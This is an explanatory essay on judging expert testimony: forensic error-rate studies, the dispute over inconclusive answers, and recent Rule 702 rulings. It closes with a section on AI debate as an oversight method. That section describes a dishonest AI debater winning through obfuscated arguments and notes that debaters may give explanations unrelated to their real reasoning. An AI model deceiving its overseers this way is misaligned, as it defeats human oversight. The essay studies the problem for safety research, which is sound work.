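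A jury told that this expert detects 90 percent of defects would probably trust him far too much. His overall accuracy would also mislead them. He is right about 810 of the 1,000 tires, or 81 percent, but someone who blamed abuse for every tire without looking would be right about 90 percent and would never find a defect. The value of his finding also depends on how common defects are. If half of the tires were defective, about 82 percent of his defect findings would be correct, with no change in his skill. The tires that reach a courtroom are not a random sample of failed tires, so a judge may not know which defect rate is closer to the truth. A low false positive rate is therefore especially valuable to a party who has to prove that something is present.

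Examiners may also call a comparison inconclusive. This is often the right response, since a smudged fingerprint may not contain enough detail for anyone to identify its source. But an examiner who knows she is being tested can avoid mistakes by calling every difficult comparison inconclusive, and then give definite answers about equally difficult evidence at work. The measured error rate can change greatly depending on how researchers score inconclusive responses. Counting them as correct rewards examiners for avoiding difficult comparisons, but counting them all as errors penalizes examiners who are honestly cautious. Researchers can also exclude these responses and calculate how often the definite answers were wrong.

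### What researchers found when they tested examiners

Moshe Kam, an engineering professor, and his colleagues ran the best-known early tests of handwriting examiners. In *Writer Identification by Professional Document Examiners* (1997), they gave more than 100 professionals and a group of laypeople six unknown documents each to compare with 24 documents by known writers. Both groups found about 88 percent of the true matches, but the professionals' rate of wrong matches was 6.5 percent, compared with 38.3 percent for the laypeople. Some of the professionals' advantage in avoiding wrong matches may have come from caution rather than greater skill at comparing handwriting, since a false match can damage a professional's reputation but has little consequence for a layperson.

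Kam and colleagues then tested signatures. *Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (2001) reported that professionals accepted about 0.5 percent of the false signatures as genuine, compared with 6.5 percent for laypeople. The professionals rejected 7 percent of the genuine signatures, and the laypeople rejected 26 percent. These results are good evidence that examiners can judge whether a signature is genuine better than laypeople can, although identifying the forger is a separate task.

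In 2022, Austin Hicklin and colleagues published a larger, FBI-funded study, *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Handwriting Comparisons*, in which 86 examiners reached 7,196 conclusions. The examiners wrongly concluded that the same person wrote both samples in 3.1 percent of comparisons between different writers, and in 8.7 percent when the writers were twins. Examiners with less than two years of formal training made more errors and were more willing to give definite answers. A judge could therefore reasonably ask a handwriting witness about formal training.

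Fingerprint examiners did better in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions* (2011), an FBI study in which Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. (A latent print is one left by accident, usually partial and often smudged.) Five examiners made a total of six false identifications, for a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, or 0.17 percent without the inconclusive responses. The second rate is about one in 600, and allowing for chance it could be as high as one in 306. False negatives were much more common, at 7.5 percent, and 85 percent of examiners made at least one. When the researchers later gave some examiners the same prints again, none of them repeated a false identification. This suggests that a second examiner who did not know the first one's answer would catch many such errors.

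Other researchers have found much higher rates. In a 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made false identifications in 4.2 percent of their conclusive comparisons of prints from different people. The researchers suspected that 35 of the errors were clerical, and without those the rate would be 0.7 percent. But removing errors after seeing the results changes what the study measures, and clerical errors can also send people to prison. Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu (2020) looked at 125 agencies that had taken a proficiency test containing two pairs of very similar prints from different people. The false positive rates for the two pairs were 15.9 and 28.1 percent.

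Prints that similar are most likely to turn up when police search a large database, which returns the closest candidates whether or not the right person is among them. In 2004 the FBI used such a search to wrongly link Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the train bombings in Madrid. His print was very similar to the one from the scene, which belonged to someone else. In a 2025 study, Hicklin and colleagues tested 156 examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's database. The examiners made false identifications in 0.2 percent of the comparisons of prints from different people, and one examiner was responsible for most of these errors. They wrongly excluded the true source in 4.2 percent of the comparisons where it was present. The results are reassuring about ordinary database searches, but less so about the rare pairs that are as similar as those in Koehler and Liu's study. There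 is no single error rate for fingerprint examiners that a judge could rely on, because the rate depends on the prints and on the examiner.

The dispute over inconclusive answers has been most intense in studies of firearms. A fired gun leaves fine scratches and dents on the bullet and on the cartridge case that held the powder, and examiners compare these marks to decide whether the same gun made them. The Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Hunt* (2023) describes a study by the Ames Laboratory, a government laboratory in Iowa, in which researchers sent each of 218 examiners 15 sets of four cartridge cases. The examiners had to decide whether the fourth case in each set came from the same gun as the other three. For the ten sets in which it did not, they gave 1,421 correct answers, 22 false identifications, and 735 inconclusive answers.

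| How to treat the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 22 out of 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Leave them out | 22 out of 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Count them as errors | 757 out of 2,178 | 34.8% |

Leaving out inconclusive answers seems best for a judge deciding whether to admit a definite identification, because the resulting error rate measures how examiners do when they reach a definite conclusion. The last row, which counts inconclusive answers as errors, is too harsh, because some cartridge cases carry too few marks to support a conclusion. But none of the figures shows how examiners would have answered the difficult comparisons if they had not known they were being scored.

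Five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. Those five were wrong in 40 percent of their 50 comparisons between different guns, while the other 213 examiners were wrong in about one in 1,000 of theirs. A court that relies on the 1.5 percent average would be too suspicious of most examiners and would badly underestimate the danger from a few. Only a test of the witness could show the judge which group the witness belongs to.

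A second study led by the FBI, *Accuracy of Comparison Decisions by Forensic Firearms Examiners* (2023), by Keith Monson and colleagues, tested 173 examiners on more difficult samples. The estimated false positive rates were 0.7 percent for bullets and 0.9 percent for cartridge cases. But when the bullets came from different guns, the examiners called about 65 percent of the comparisons inconclusive rather than ruling out a match.

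Examiners volunteer for these studies, and some drop out before they finish. The statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry argue that so many responses are missing from recent studies that nobody can calculate a true error rate from them. If examiners who find the samples difficult are more likely to drop out, the published rates are too low. An audit of actual casework also gives some reason for concern. In 2008 the Michigan State Police reexamined 283 randomly chosen cases from Detroit's firearms unit and found false identifications or false exclusions in 10 percent of them. The auditors could check the original results only against their own second examination, and the Detroit unit may have been unusually bad, but its examiners had not known their work would be checked.

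### Whether experience can replace measured accuracy

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised President Obama, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, usually called the PCAST report. It followed a series of exonerations of people whom juries had convicted partly on forensic evidence. The council accepted that examiners may rely on subjective judgment. But it argued that when a method consists mainly of an examiner's judgment, the only way to establish its accuracy is to test it on samples whose true source the tester knows. In the council's view, neither long experience nor agreement among examiners could replace such tests. The council also held that how often a feature occurs "is not a matter of 'judgment'" but something for researchers to measure.

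The council wanted large studies with realistic samples, in which examiners did not know the answers and researchers did not change the rules partway through. It calculated false positive rates from conclusive answers only, and it wanted jurors to hear the upper end of the plausible range. For fingerprints, jurors would hear that the rate might be as high as one in 306 according to one study, or one in 18 according to another. On this basis the council accepted fingerprint comparison as valid, although with more errors than many jurors would expect. It found that firearms comparison fell short, because only the Ames study was well enough designed and one study was not enough. It found no adequate support for identifying people from bite marks.

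Prosecutors and forensic examiners objected strongly. The National District Attorneys Association argued that some forensic methods are not sciences and that a method based on experience does not need studies of this kind. It called the council's criteria arbitrary and complained that the council had no firearms examiners among its members. The FBI objected that the council had ignored studies that met the council's own standards. The Department of Justice later argued that black-box studies are not always necessary.

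The prosecutors are right that *Kumho Tire* does not require judges to ask about error rates. But it does require experience-based testimony to be reliable, so a method called "experience-based" still needs evidence that it works. The council replied in 2017 that none of its critics had identified another way to show that a subjective method is accurate. The National Academies consider one possibility, having a second examiner repeat the comparison without knowing the first result. This mainly shows whether examiners agree, and two examiners with the same training may make the same mistake.

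The council's reply is strongest for the experts it had in mind, who compare patterns. Researchers can test firearms examiners on a thousand cartridges fired from known guns, but they cannot assemble a thousand couriers and know for certain which ones traffickers had threatened. If judges excluded every expert whose accuracy had not been measured, juries would lose the detective who explains how dealers package drugs, and a study could not fix that. The committee that amended Rule 702 in 2023 allowed for this difference in its notes, which advise judges to obtain an estimate of a forensic method's error rate "where possible". When a profession could have produced an estimate but has not done so after decades of testifying, its members' experience is a poor excuse for the lack of one.

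### How courts have divided

Most courts have continued to admit comparisons that rest on an examiner's judgment. In *United States v. Mallory* (2018), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the admission of a handwriting expert's testimony. The court conceded that handwriting analysis may lack the empirical support of scientific disciplines, but thought that training and the volume of writing they inspect help examiners notice things laypeople miss. Volume alone is weak evidence of accuracy if nobody tells the examiner when she is wrong. Kam's results would have been a better reason to admit the testimony.

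A federal trial judge in New York was more exacting in *Almeciga v. Center for Investigative Reporting* (2016). The issue was whether someone had disguised her own handwriting, and the judge noted that examiners are much worse at detecting disguise than at recognizing a forged signature. He advised courts to examine whether the witness has real expertise in "the specific task at hand" before admitting such testimony, and he excluded the expert.

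The two leading recent decisions on firearms comparison, both from the first half of 2023, seem to conflict. *Hunt* arose from two shootings in Oklahoma City in early 2019. The police found four cartridge cases but no gun. Howard Kong, an examiner from the federal firearms bureau, concluded that the same gun had fired all four. A jury convicted Dominic Hunt of possessing the ammunition, which was illegal for him because he had a felony conviction. Hunt argued that nobody had shown firearms comparison to be scientifically valid, but the trial judge let Kong testify without holding a hearing.

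The Tenth Circuit affirmed, but it avoided ruling on firearms comparison in general. Judge Harris Hartz noted that examiners ordinarily declare a match when they see "sufficient agreement", a standard that the President's council had called circular. Kong's testimony was more definite, because he had counted 15 to 20 consecutive matching scratches. Under a rule that the researchers Alfred Biasotti and John Murdock published in 1997, six in a row are enough for an identification.

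Other people can test a rule like that, and researchers had already done so. In one study of 4,188 comparisons, they found no more than four consecutive matches between three-dimensional marks from different sources. Another group programmed a computer to apply the rule to bullets. The program identified 29 of 30 matching pairs and made no false identifications in 12,960 comparisons of bullets from different guns. Hartz concluded that any weakness in the trial judge's general ruling was harmless because the evidence for this rule was so strong.

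*Hunt* is therefore weaker support for unexplained judgment than it first appears, since the court relied on the part of Kong's reasoning that he could state. Kong still had to decide by eye whether two scratches lined up, and whether they came from this gun or from a factory tool that had marked many guns in the same way. The computer's success does not show how well he makes either judgment. Carlson's case had the same division between a rule and the judgment needed to apply it, although Kong's rule had far better support. Kong had also passed yearly proficiency tests, which is some evidence of his skill if the tests were hard enough.

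Hunt's lawyers did little to expose these gaps and did not cross-examine Kong. A third judge, Nancy Moritz, agreed with the result but objected that her colleagues had relied on technical papers outside the record. Hartz answered that the prosecutors' brief had linked to a website summarizing those papers, and that a court cannot evaluate studies by counting their titles.

Hartz also rejected the argument that inconclusive answers in the Ames study were errors. He thought that an inconclusive finding does not harm a defendant, which is often true. But if the police seize an innocent man's gun and the examiner cannot rule out that it fired the bullet, the man loses evidence that might have cleared him.

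Three months later, in *Abruquah v. State* (2023), the Supreme Court of Maryland, the state's highest court, ordered a new trial in a murder case. An examiner had told the jury, without qualification, that bullets from the scene came from a gun that Kobina Abruquah acknowledged was his. After a four-day hearing, the trial judge had found firearms comparison reliable enough to admit. The higher court held, four to three, that he should not have allowed the unqualified conclusion. Chief Justice Matthew Fader wrote for the majority that the studies supported testimony that the marks on the bullets were consistent with that gun, but not testimony that the gun had fired them.

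Newsday's *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials* notes that the majority did not question that firearms identification is generally reliable. Fader objected that this examiner claimed more than examiners had shown they could do. Many guns might leave marks consistent with those on a bullet, but only one gun fired it. The majority was troubled by the high proportion of inconclusive answers in the FBI's second study and by the examiners' inconsistency. When examiners looked again at bullets that different guns had fired, they repeated their earlier answer only about two thirds of the time.

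The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, the examiners' professional body, disagreed with the ruling. It argued that the majority had overlooked foundational parts of the discipline, given jurors too small a role, and not explained clearly what counts as unqualified testimony. The last complaint has some merit, since jurors may get the same impression from an examiner who says the marks are consistent as from one who declares a match. Maryland's courts have since had to work out which wording is acceptable. *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that an appeals court approved testimony that a single unknown gun "could not be excluded" as the source of evidence from two crime scenes.

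The two courts disagreed less than the outcomes suggest. The court in Hartz had evidence about a specific rule that nobody had challenged at trial, while the court in Fader heard four days of testimony about the ordinary, more subjective method. Both courts considered accuracy studies relevant to a skill that examiners learn largely through practice. But neither had a measured error rate for the testifying examiner on evidence like that in the case, and the Ames results show how much examiners can differ.

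## Deciding whether to exclude, limit or admit the opinion

After hearing a witness's explanation and seeing any test results, a trial judge has four main choices. The judge can exclude the opinion, admit general background about the field without a conclusion about the case, admit the opinion with limits on its wording, or admit it in full and leave its weaknesses to cross-examination.

### What speaks for each ruling

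Exclusion protects jurors from errors they may be unable to notice, but it is also the most severe ruling. A party who needs an expert and loses the only one usually loses the case, as the Carmichaels did, even though the expert may have been right.

General background testimony suits a witness who knows a field well but cannot reliably judge the case at hand. The committee's 2000 notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence give the example of experts who explain blood clotting, or how financial markets respond to corporate reports, without knowing anything about the facts of the lawsuit. A judge can also let an expert address some of the facts. The National Academies describe *United States v. King* (2018), a prosecution over clinics that prescribed painkillers. A medical expert explained the standards of pain management and the "red flags" of painkiller abuse to the jury, and described how the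 clinics operated, but could not say definitively that any particular prescription was illegitimate. The Eighth Circuit held that the trial judge had properly admitted this testimony.

Jurors may still draw the conclusion that the expert left out. If a detective testifies that dealers often keep guns near their drugs, and the police found a gun near the defendant's drugs, the conclusion is obvious. But because the jurors draw it themselves, the defense lawyer can argue against it without contradicting an expert.

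Limits on wording let the jury hear only what the witness's experience supports. In its 2023 notes, the committee advises forensic experts not to claim absolute certainty, or "a reasonable degree of scientific certainty", if their method is subjective. Judges can also avoid calling the witness an "expert" in front of the jury, so that jurors do not think the court is vouching for him.

Jurors may not notice careful wording. The Justice Department lets its examiners declare a "source identification" as long as they do not claim certainty. Capra (2024), in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, writes that he sat through four explanations of how this differs from a "match" and never understood the difference. Capra is a law professor who has advised the committee as its reporter since 1996, so a juror who hears the phrase once is unlikely to understand it better.

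Admitting the opinion in full makes sense when jurors can judge its weakness for themselves. For example, two engineers may make opposite assumptions about whether a driver braked before a crash, and jurors who have heard the driver testify can decide which assumption is right. The committee gives the example of an expert who has a sufficient basis for an opinion but has not read every study on the subject.

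### The 2023 amendment

Since 2000, Rule 702 had required an expert to have sufficient facts or data and to apply reliable methods reliably. But many judges admitted opinions in full without first deciding whether they were reliable, treating a thin factual basis or a misapplied method as a question of weight for the jury. The committee called such rulings incorrect and amended the rule, effective December 1, 2023.

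Capra says the mistake comes from confusing two standards. For some preliminary questions, a judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact. But a judge applying Rule 702 must personally find it more likely than not that the expert meets its requirements. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a mechanic has examined enough failed brakes to support his opinion. The judge should exclude the opinion under Rule 702, but would admit it under the lenient standard if a reasonable juror could find the mechanic's experience sufficient.

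The confusion was understandable. The *Daubert* majority had mentioned the standard of proof only in a footnote, while its remark about "shaky but admissible evidence" was in the main text. Some courts were also repeating formulas older than *Daubert* itself. Mickus (2025), in *Amended Rule 702 in 2025*, traces the Eighth Circuit's general rule that an opinion's factual basis affects only its credibility to a 1988 case, and a similar rule in the Fifth Circuit to 1987. (Mickus is a lawyer and an advocate for the defense side in these disputes.)

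The committee also worried that jurors would not notice when an expert claims too much. A judge may know no more about the field than jurors do, but can hold a hearing, order a written explanation and read the studies. An appeals court can also review the judge's decision.

Under the amendment, the party offering the expert must demonstrate "to the court that it is more likely than not" that the testimony meets the rule's requirements. The rule also used to require that the expert had reliably applied his methods, and it now requires that the expert's *opinion* "reflects a reliable application" of them. The judge therefore considers what the expert claims as well as what he did. For example, a firearms examiner may compare two bullets carefully, but even a sound comparison does not support testimony that her method is never wrong.

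Capra had drafted a blunter version that would have required that the witness "does not overstate" the conclusions the method supports. The Justice Department opposed it, arguing that its own guidelines would restrain examiners. Other committee members foresaw endless arguments about words, such as whether an accident expert could say that a driver "definitely" caused a crash. Judge Thomas Schroeder suggested the milder wording as a compromise. Under the notes, judges should not "nitpick" an expert's phrasing. Capra admits that the change is subtle and that subtle rules are a problem because judges may miss them.

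### How appeals courts have applied it

The Eighth Circuit upheld an exclusion under the amended rule in June 2025. A surgeon had given Julie Sprafka an artificial knee made by DePuy. Four years later another surgeon, Kristoffer Breien, replaced it because its metal baseplate had come loose from her shinbone. Sprafka alleged that the new model came loose more often than an earlier one because DePuy had made the pockets on the underside of the plate shallower. Her expert, the biomedical engineer Mari Truman, was prepared to testify that the design was defective and that a safer one existed.

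Loken (2025), in *Julie Sprafka v. Medical Device Business Services, Inc*, agreed with the trial judge that Truman had no reliable basis for saying that this artificial knee failed more often than others. Truman relied mainly on two published case studies, of fifteen and three patients. The studies counted the knees that had come loose but not the total number implanted, and fifteen failures would be alarming among 100 implants but not among 10,000. Registry data seemed to show that surgeons had to replace this model no more often than its competitors. Truman also had not said how deep the pockets should have been.

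Truman also relied on experience, though it was Breien's rather than her own. Breien had testified that he and his partners saw an "unacceptably" high rate of failures with this knee, but he admitted that he did not know the actual rate. Surgeons who repair failed knees see many failures and may not see the patients whose knees work well. Breien's impression was a good reason to measure the failure rate, but it could not replace that measurement.

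The case also shows that excluding an expert can defeat a claim, since Sprafka's design defect claim failed without Truman. DePuy had applied for approval of a new baseplate in 2017, and Loken acknowledged that the evidence might have been enough to show that the company knew of problems with the old one and gave no adequate warning. But Sprafka's lawyers had not pursued that claim on appeal.

Two months later, the Ninth Circuit considered a doctor's own experience. Peter Engilis had sprayed the weedkiller Roundup around his homes for 25 years and developed a form of leukemia. His expert, the oncologist Andrew Schneider, listed the possible causes and ruled out the alternatives to Roundup. He ruled out obesity because a fact sheet of unclear origin described Engilis as "negative" for it. At a hearing, a lawyer for the manufacturer, Monsanto, showed Schneider medical records that put Engilis's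 body mass index at about 33, above the obesity threshold of 30. Schneider answered that body fat matters more than the index, but conceded that he had never examined Engilis and could not say whether he was obese.

Schneider then changed his argument and testified that obesity does not cause this cancer (CLL). In 34 years of practice he had seen "fat people get CLL" and "skinny people get CLL". That observation is compatible with obesity having a large effect. If half the population were obese and obesity doubled the risk, one patient in three would still not be obese.

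In *Engilis v. Monsanto Company*, Christen (2025) upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert. She accepted that clinical experience can supply the facts or data that Rule 702 requires, and may be necessary when a disease is so rare that few people have studied it. But she wrote that a "mere talismanic invocation" of experience is not enough, especially for a common disease with a large literature. She also wrote that the rule contains no presumption in favor of admitting experts, although earlier Ninth Circuit opinions had suggested one. She applied the rule as it stood before the amendment and said the new version would have led to the same result.

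Schneider may have been right about obesity. The night before the hearing, he found an online article that, he said, reported that only three of forty studies linked obesity to this group of cancers. He had not cited it in his report, so Christen would not let him rely on it to save his opinion. She ruled on whether he had shown a basis for his view and did not decide whether obesity causes the disease.

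According to Mickus, the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, reversed a verdict of more than $20 million in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) because the trial judge had let an expert testify without examining whether the facts supported his opinion. Chief Judge Moore wrote for eight of the ten judges who took part, and Judges Reyna and Stark dissented in part.

The Fourth Circuit reached the opposite result in August 2025. Lee Ann Sommerville lived near a chemical plant in South Charleston, West Virginia, that had released ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. Her expert, Ranajit Sahu, used a standard computer model to estimate how much of the gas reached the neighborhood between 1984 and 2019. The trial judge accepted the model but excluded Sahu because of the data he put into it. For instance, Sahu used emissions figures that the plant's owner had called "drastically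 overstated" and applied wind measurements from 1985 and 1986 to all 36 years.

The Fourth Circuit held 2–1 that the trial judge had abused their discretion, because questions about an opinion's "factual underpinnings" affect its weight, not its admissibility. Chief Judge Albert Diaz dissented. He thought that choosing the data was part of Sahu's method, since even a sound model produces bad estimates from bad data, and that the trial judge had done what Rule 702 requires.

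Taken literally, the majority's statement is the one the committee had just rejected. But in a footnote the majority agreed that a judge may exclude an opinion that lacks sufficient support. It objected only to excluding an expert because the judge would have chosen different data or thinks the conclusion is wrong. With that qualification the ruling is easier to defend, because Sahu had given reasons for his choices. Mickus nevertheless cites two trial court rulings, in Maryland and South Carolina, that relied on the broader statement within weeks to leave such objections to the jury.

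The plant's owners, Union Carbide and Covestro, asked the Supreme Court to review the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) described a split in which the First and Fourth Circuits always treat an opinion's factual basis as a matter of weight, while five other appeals courts require the judge to examine it first. Sommerville's lawyers replied that "there is no fissure", according to Law360's *Woman: Supreme Court Review Not Needed In Dispute Over Expert Admissibility* (2026). The Supreme Court's docket for *Union Carbide Corporation, et al., Petitioners v. Lee Ann Sommerville* (2026) shows that it declined to hear the case on May 26, 2026. Such a refusal does not endorse the ruling below, so trial judges in different regions still work from different statements of the law.

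### Can cross-examination expose an unstated error?

These rulings reflect a disagreement about cross-examination. Everyone accepts that a good lawyer can expose a flaw in reasoning that an expert has explained, but people disagree about whether a lawyer can do so when the expert has stated a judgment without explaining it.

The President's Council took the strictest view, but only of experts who compare patterns such as fingerprints. With the help of Eric Lander, one of the council's leaders, Capra drafted a new Rule 707 that would have excluded forensic examiners unless studies had shown their method to be accurate and tests had shown that they could apply it. The best argument for this view is that a mistaken judgment can sound the same as a correct one. In the Ames study of cartridge cases, five examiners made nearly all the false identifications, and a lawyer could question all the examiners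 about their training and confidence without finding those five. Supporters of exclusion can add that a profession has little reason to pay for tests it might fail while judges admit its members' testimony without them.

The committee rejected the draft because members thought it overlapped with Rule 702, did not define "forensic", and singled out one group of experts when others were just as questionable. Extending it to every expert would have met the last objection, but it would also have excluded witnesses who cannot be tested properly.

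The committee instead allows testimony from experience if the witness explains it and claims no more than the experience supports. Bennett took this approach in *Valencia-Lopez*, and so did Christen in *Engilis*. Their best argument is that a cross-examiner can check an explanation. For example, Schneider had named the fact sheet as his reason for eliminating obesity, so Monsanto's lawyer could confront him with medical records that contradicted it. When he later said that he had considered Engilis's weight as a cause and "rejected it", he left the lawyer nothing comparable to check. But a witness can give a plausible explanation and still be wrong more often than anyone realizes, which is why the council wanted tests.

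Others would leave more to the jury. The trial judge in *Valencia-Lopez* ruled that objections to the agent's testimony went mainly to its weight, and many plaintiffs' lawyers told the committee that existing law presumed expert testimony to be reliable. The Fourth Circuit majority holds a narrower version of this view, accepting that judges may exclude opinions without sufficient support. Its opinion also gives a good reason for caution, because it shows that a judge can make mistakes when screening an expert. Those mistakes are not tested by cross-examination. The trial judge had faulted Sahu's wind data partly on the ground that one place cannot have winds from several directions at once. The majority pointed out that winds at different heights often blow in different directions, which is one of the conditions that produce tornadoes. Even Diaz thought the trial judge should not have taken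 up the science of wind.

Defenders of the jury can also say that cross-examination works even when an expert hasn't explained an opinion. A lawyer can ask how the witness knows, and if the witness has no answer, the jurors can consider that when they weigh the opinion. The lawyer can also ask about fees and past mistakes, or point to evidence that contradicts the opinion.

This reply depends on jurors treating a missing explanation as a weakness. They may instead take it as a sign of mastery, particularly when the witness is a confident professional. In a survey that Judge Lewis Kaplan described and Capra quotes, 84 percent of lawyers said that how adamantly an expert supports their side was an important consideration in choosing one. The survey did not measure how jurors react, but it suggests that an expert's firmness in court is a poor guide to accuracy, because lawyers choose experts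 partly for that firmness.

Cross-examination can therefore show that a witness gave no reasons, and sometimes that other evidence contradicts him, but not where an unstated judgment went wrong or how often he makes such errors. It is most useful when jurors have other evidence on the same point. In *Valencia-Lopez*, the two sides' experts disagreed about coerced drivers, but jurors had no count of cases to help them decide between the two. The committee's approach seems right for testimony of this kind, because requiring a witness to explain an estimate can reveal that he had no basis for it. The council's stricter demand still suits professions that could easily test their members.

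### Police witnesses and civil plaintiffs' experts

Broad discretion lets trial judges treat similar witnesses differently, and critics such as Denbeaux and Risinger have complained that judges are easier on prosecutors' experts than on experts for people suing companies.

In a digest of rulings that Capra gave the committee, forensic experts had overstated their conclusions in about 25 percent of reported federal criminal cases (presumably those involving forensic testimony). In one case, from 2013, a ballistics expert claimed to be 100 percent certain of a match. The judge allowed the testimony out of respect for "the long-standing tradition of allowing the unfettered testimony of qualified ballistics experts". In 2006 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, found no error in admitting testimony that a method of identifying footprints had an error rate of zero.

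Prosecutors also have more influence over the rules than plaintiffs do. According to Capra, the committee has since 1996 adopted only one amendment to the evidence rules that the Justice Department opposed.

In the recent case of *Sprafka*, the Eighth Circuit upheld the exclusion of testimony from an engineer who could not establish how often a knee implant failed. A year later, however, in *Dixson*, the court upheld the admission of testimony from a detective who had no quantifiable data on drug dealers.

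The two witnesses made different claims, which is part of the reply. Truman's opinion depended on a comparison of failure rates, and registries of knee implants exist. The detective mostly described how dealers work, for which there is no comparable registry. This does not remove the difference entirely, because a statement about what dealers usually do is also a claim about frequency, though a vaguer one.

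The way cases reach appeals courts also makes trial judges seem to favor police witnesses over plaintiffs' experts more than they may. Prosecutors cannot appeal an acquittal, so a criminal appeal about an expert usually comes from a convicted defendant challenging the judge's decision to let the expert testify. A plaintiff whose only expert is excluded often loses at once and appeals the exclusion. Because appeals courts defer to trial judges, they will publish many opinions upholding the admission of police witnesses and many upholding the exclusion of plaintiffs' experts, even if trial judges treat both groups alike.

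Appeals courts do sometimes rule against admitting expert testimony by police, as in *Valencia-Lopez*. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2025) describes another example, *United States v. Glenn*, in which the Sixth Circuit held that a trial judge should not have let an officer testify as an expert about the meaning of text messages written mostly in common words.

These replies weaken the comparison between *Sprafka* and *Dixson*, but they do not excuse the rulings on ballistics and footprints. No finite test could show that a method is never wrong, so those judges admitted claims that nobody could have supported. They ruled before the 2023 amendment, whose notes warn against such claims. But Capra's figure does not settle whether judges favor prosecutors, because he did not count overstatements by civil experts, which he thinks are also common.

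Judges could make unequal treatment easier to detect by writing down their reasons. If a judge excluded a surgeon's impression of failed knees but later admitted a detective's impression of drug dealers, and neither witness had counted cases, the judge would have to explain why the detective was more reliable. The losing side could challenge that explanation on appeal.

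## Why an AI debater's unexplained judgment is hard to check

Trial judges must rule on experts who know more about their subjects than the judges do. Researchers who train AI systems face a similar problem when a system's answers are too complex for a person to check. One proposed method is AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. Debate works best when the debaters can give reasons the debate judge can examine, so it helps much less when a debater's answer rests on patterns it learned from data and cannot explain step by step.

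### How AI debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018. Beth Barnes, who ran early experiments on it, explained the idea in a podcast interview with Filan (2021). Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. Two copies of the same model propose different destinations and criticize each other's choice. One objects that the traveler's passport won't be ready in time. The other replies that an expedited passport costs less than the extra airfare to the rival destination. The debate judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which side won.

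The verdict serves mainly as a training signal. Developers reward the winners of many debates and hope that the models learn to give correct answers because a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Barnes stressed that a single transcript proves little. An answer may survive only because the opponent missed the best objection, so its survival is evidence only if the opponent is good at finding flaws.

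Debate could also save a lot of checking. The full case for a complex answer may contain millions of claims, each resting on smaller ones, but an opponent who knows where the flaw is can lead the debate judge directly to it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI programmer that submits a large change to a company's software. Its opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, and the opponent disputes a step that relies on a library of shared code. They end up disagreeing only about which version of the library the company runs, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

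Irving, Christiano and Amodei supported this hope with a mathematical result. In their model, an answer is right if its defender can open with an argument and then answer every possible reply until the debate judge can see that it has won. They proved that a debate judge with modest computing power could settle extremely hard questions this way. But they assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power and could therefore always find a flaw if there was one.

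### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose they are debating whether a number several hundred digits long is prime, and it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors on an ordinary computer.

The dishonest debater says the number is prime. It divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The opponent picks a range to challenge, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten, and they repeat the process. After six rounds, the chance that the opponent is still pursuing a false claim is one in a million. The debate almost always ends at a range that contains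 no factor, so the debate judge rules for the dishonest debater.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument. In the example, the honest debater can also explain the fast test and prove that it works, but other subjects may offer no such test. In Barnes's experiments, people who knew physics took the debaters' role and argued over physics problems before online workers who knew little about the subject. Obfuscated arguments arose without anyone designing them, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that training could push AI debaters toward the same tactic.

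### What an opponent can attack

How well a debate works depends on what kind of statement the debaters disagree about. The debate judge can check some statements directly, such as a quotation from a manual, a calculation or the version number of a library. If one of these is false, the opponent only has to point it out.

Many other statements are too large to check at once, but a debater can break them into smaller claims. For instance, the statement that a function always returns the right value breaks down into claims about what each line does. An opponent can attack any of those claims, although it may not know which one is false.

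An unexplained judgment gives the other debater neither a fact to look up nor a smaller claim to dispute. Suppose the AI programmer's opponent says that the new code will probably fail under heavy traffic. The opponent has seen millions of programs in training, and it may well be right. Its prediction comes from the combined effect of a vast number of numerical settings adjusted during training, not from a list of warning signs. Like a perfume tester who recognizes an odor, it may be unable to say how it knows. If the programmer disagrees, it can only reply that the code seems fine to it, and the debate judge is left with two assertions.

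Barnes told Filan that debate works badly, or at least very inefficiently, for knowledge of the form "this heuristic worked on all the training data I've seen." Someone would have to go back through the training data to check such a claim inside a debate, and do so again for each new claim of that kind.

Her point is too strong when a debater can state a rule. If the debater says nine in ten programs with a certain feature crashed, the debate judge could have someone draw a hundred such programs at random and count the crashes. The sample has to be random, because examples the debaters choose prove very little. If the rule held for 9,000 of 10,000 programs, one debater could present a hundred that crashed and the other a hundred that did not, all of them genuine. But a model's judgment often depends on many faint cues at once, and then there is no stated rule to test this way.

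The debate judge could demand an explanation, but a debater, like a human witness, might give one that has little to do with how it reached its judgment. Refuting that explanation would not show that the debater's judgment was wrong.

Barnes also mentioned a check that is impossible with human debaters. Researchers can save a copy of an AI debater early in the debate, before it has seen how the argument develops, and later ask the copy the same questions as the original. This catches a debater that changes its answers to suit its argument. It is less useful against a mistaken pattern the model learned in training, because the copy has the same pattern and will tend to repeat the mistake.

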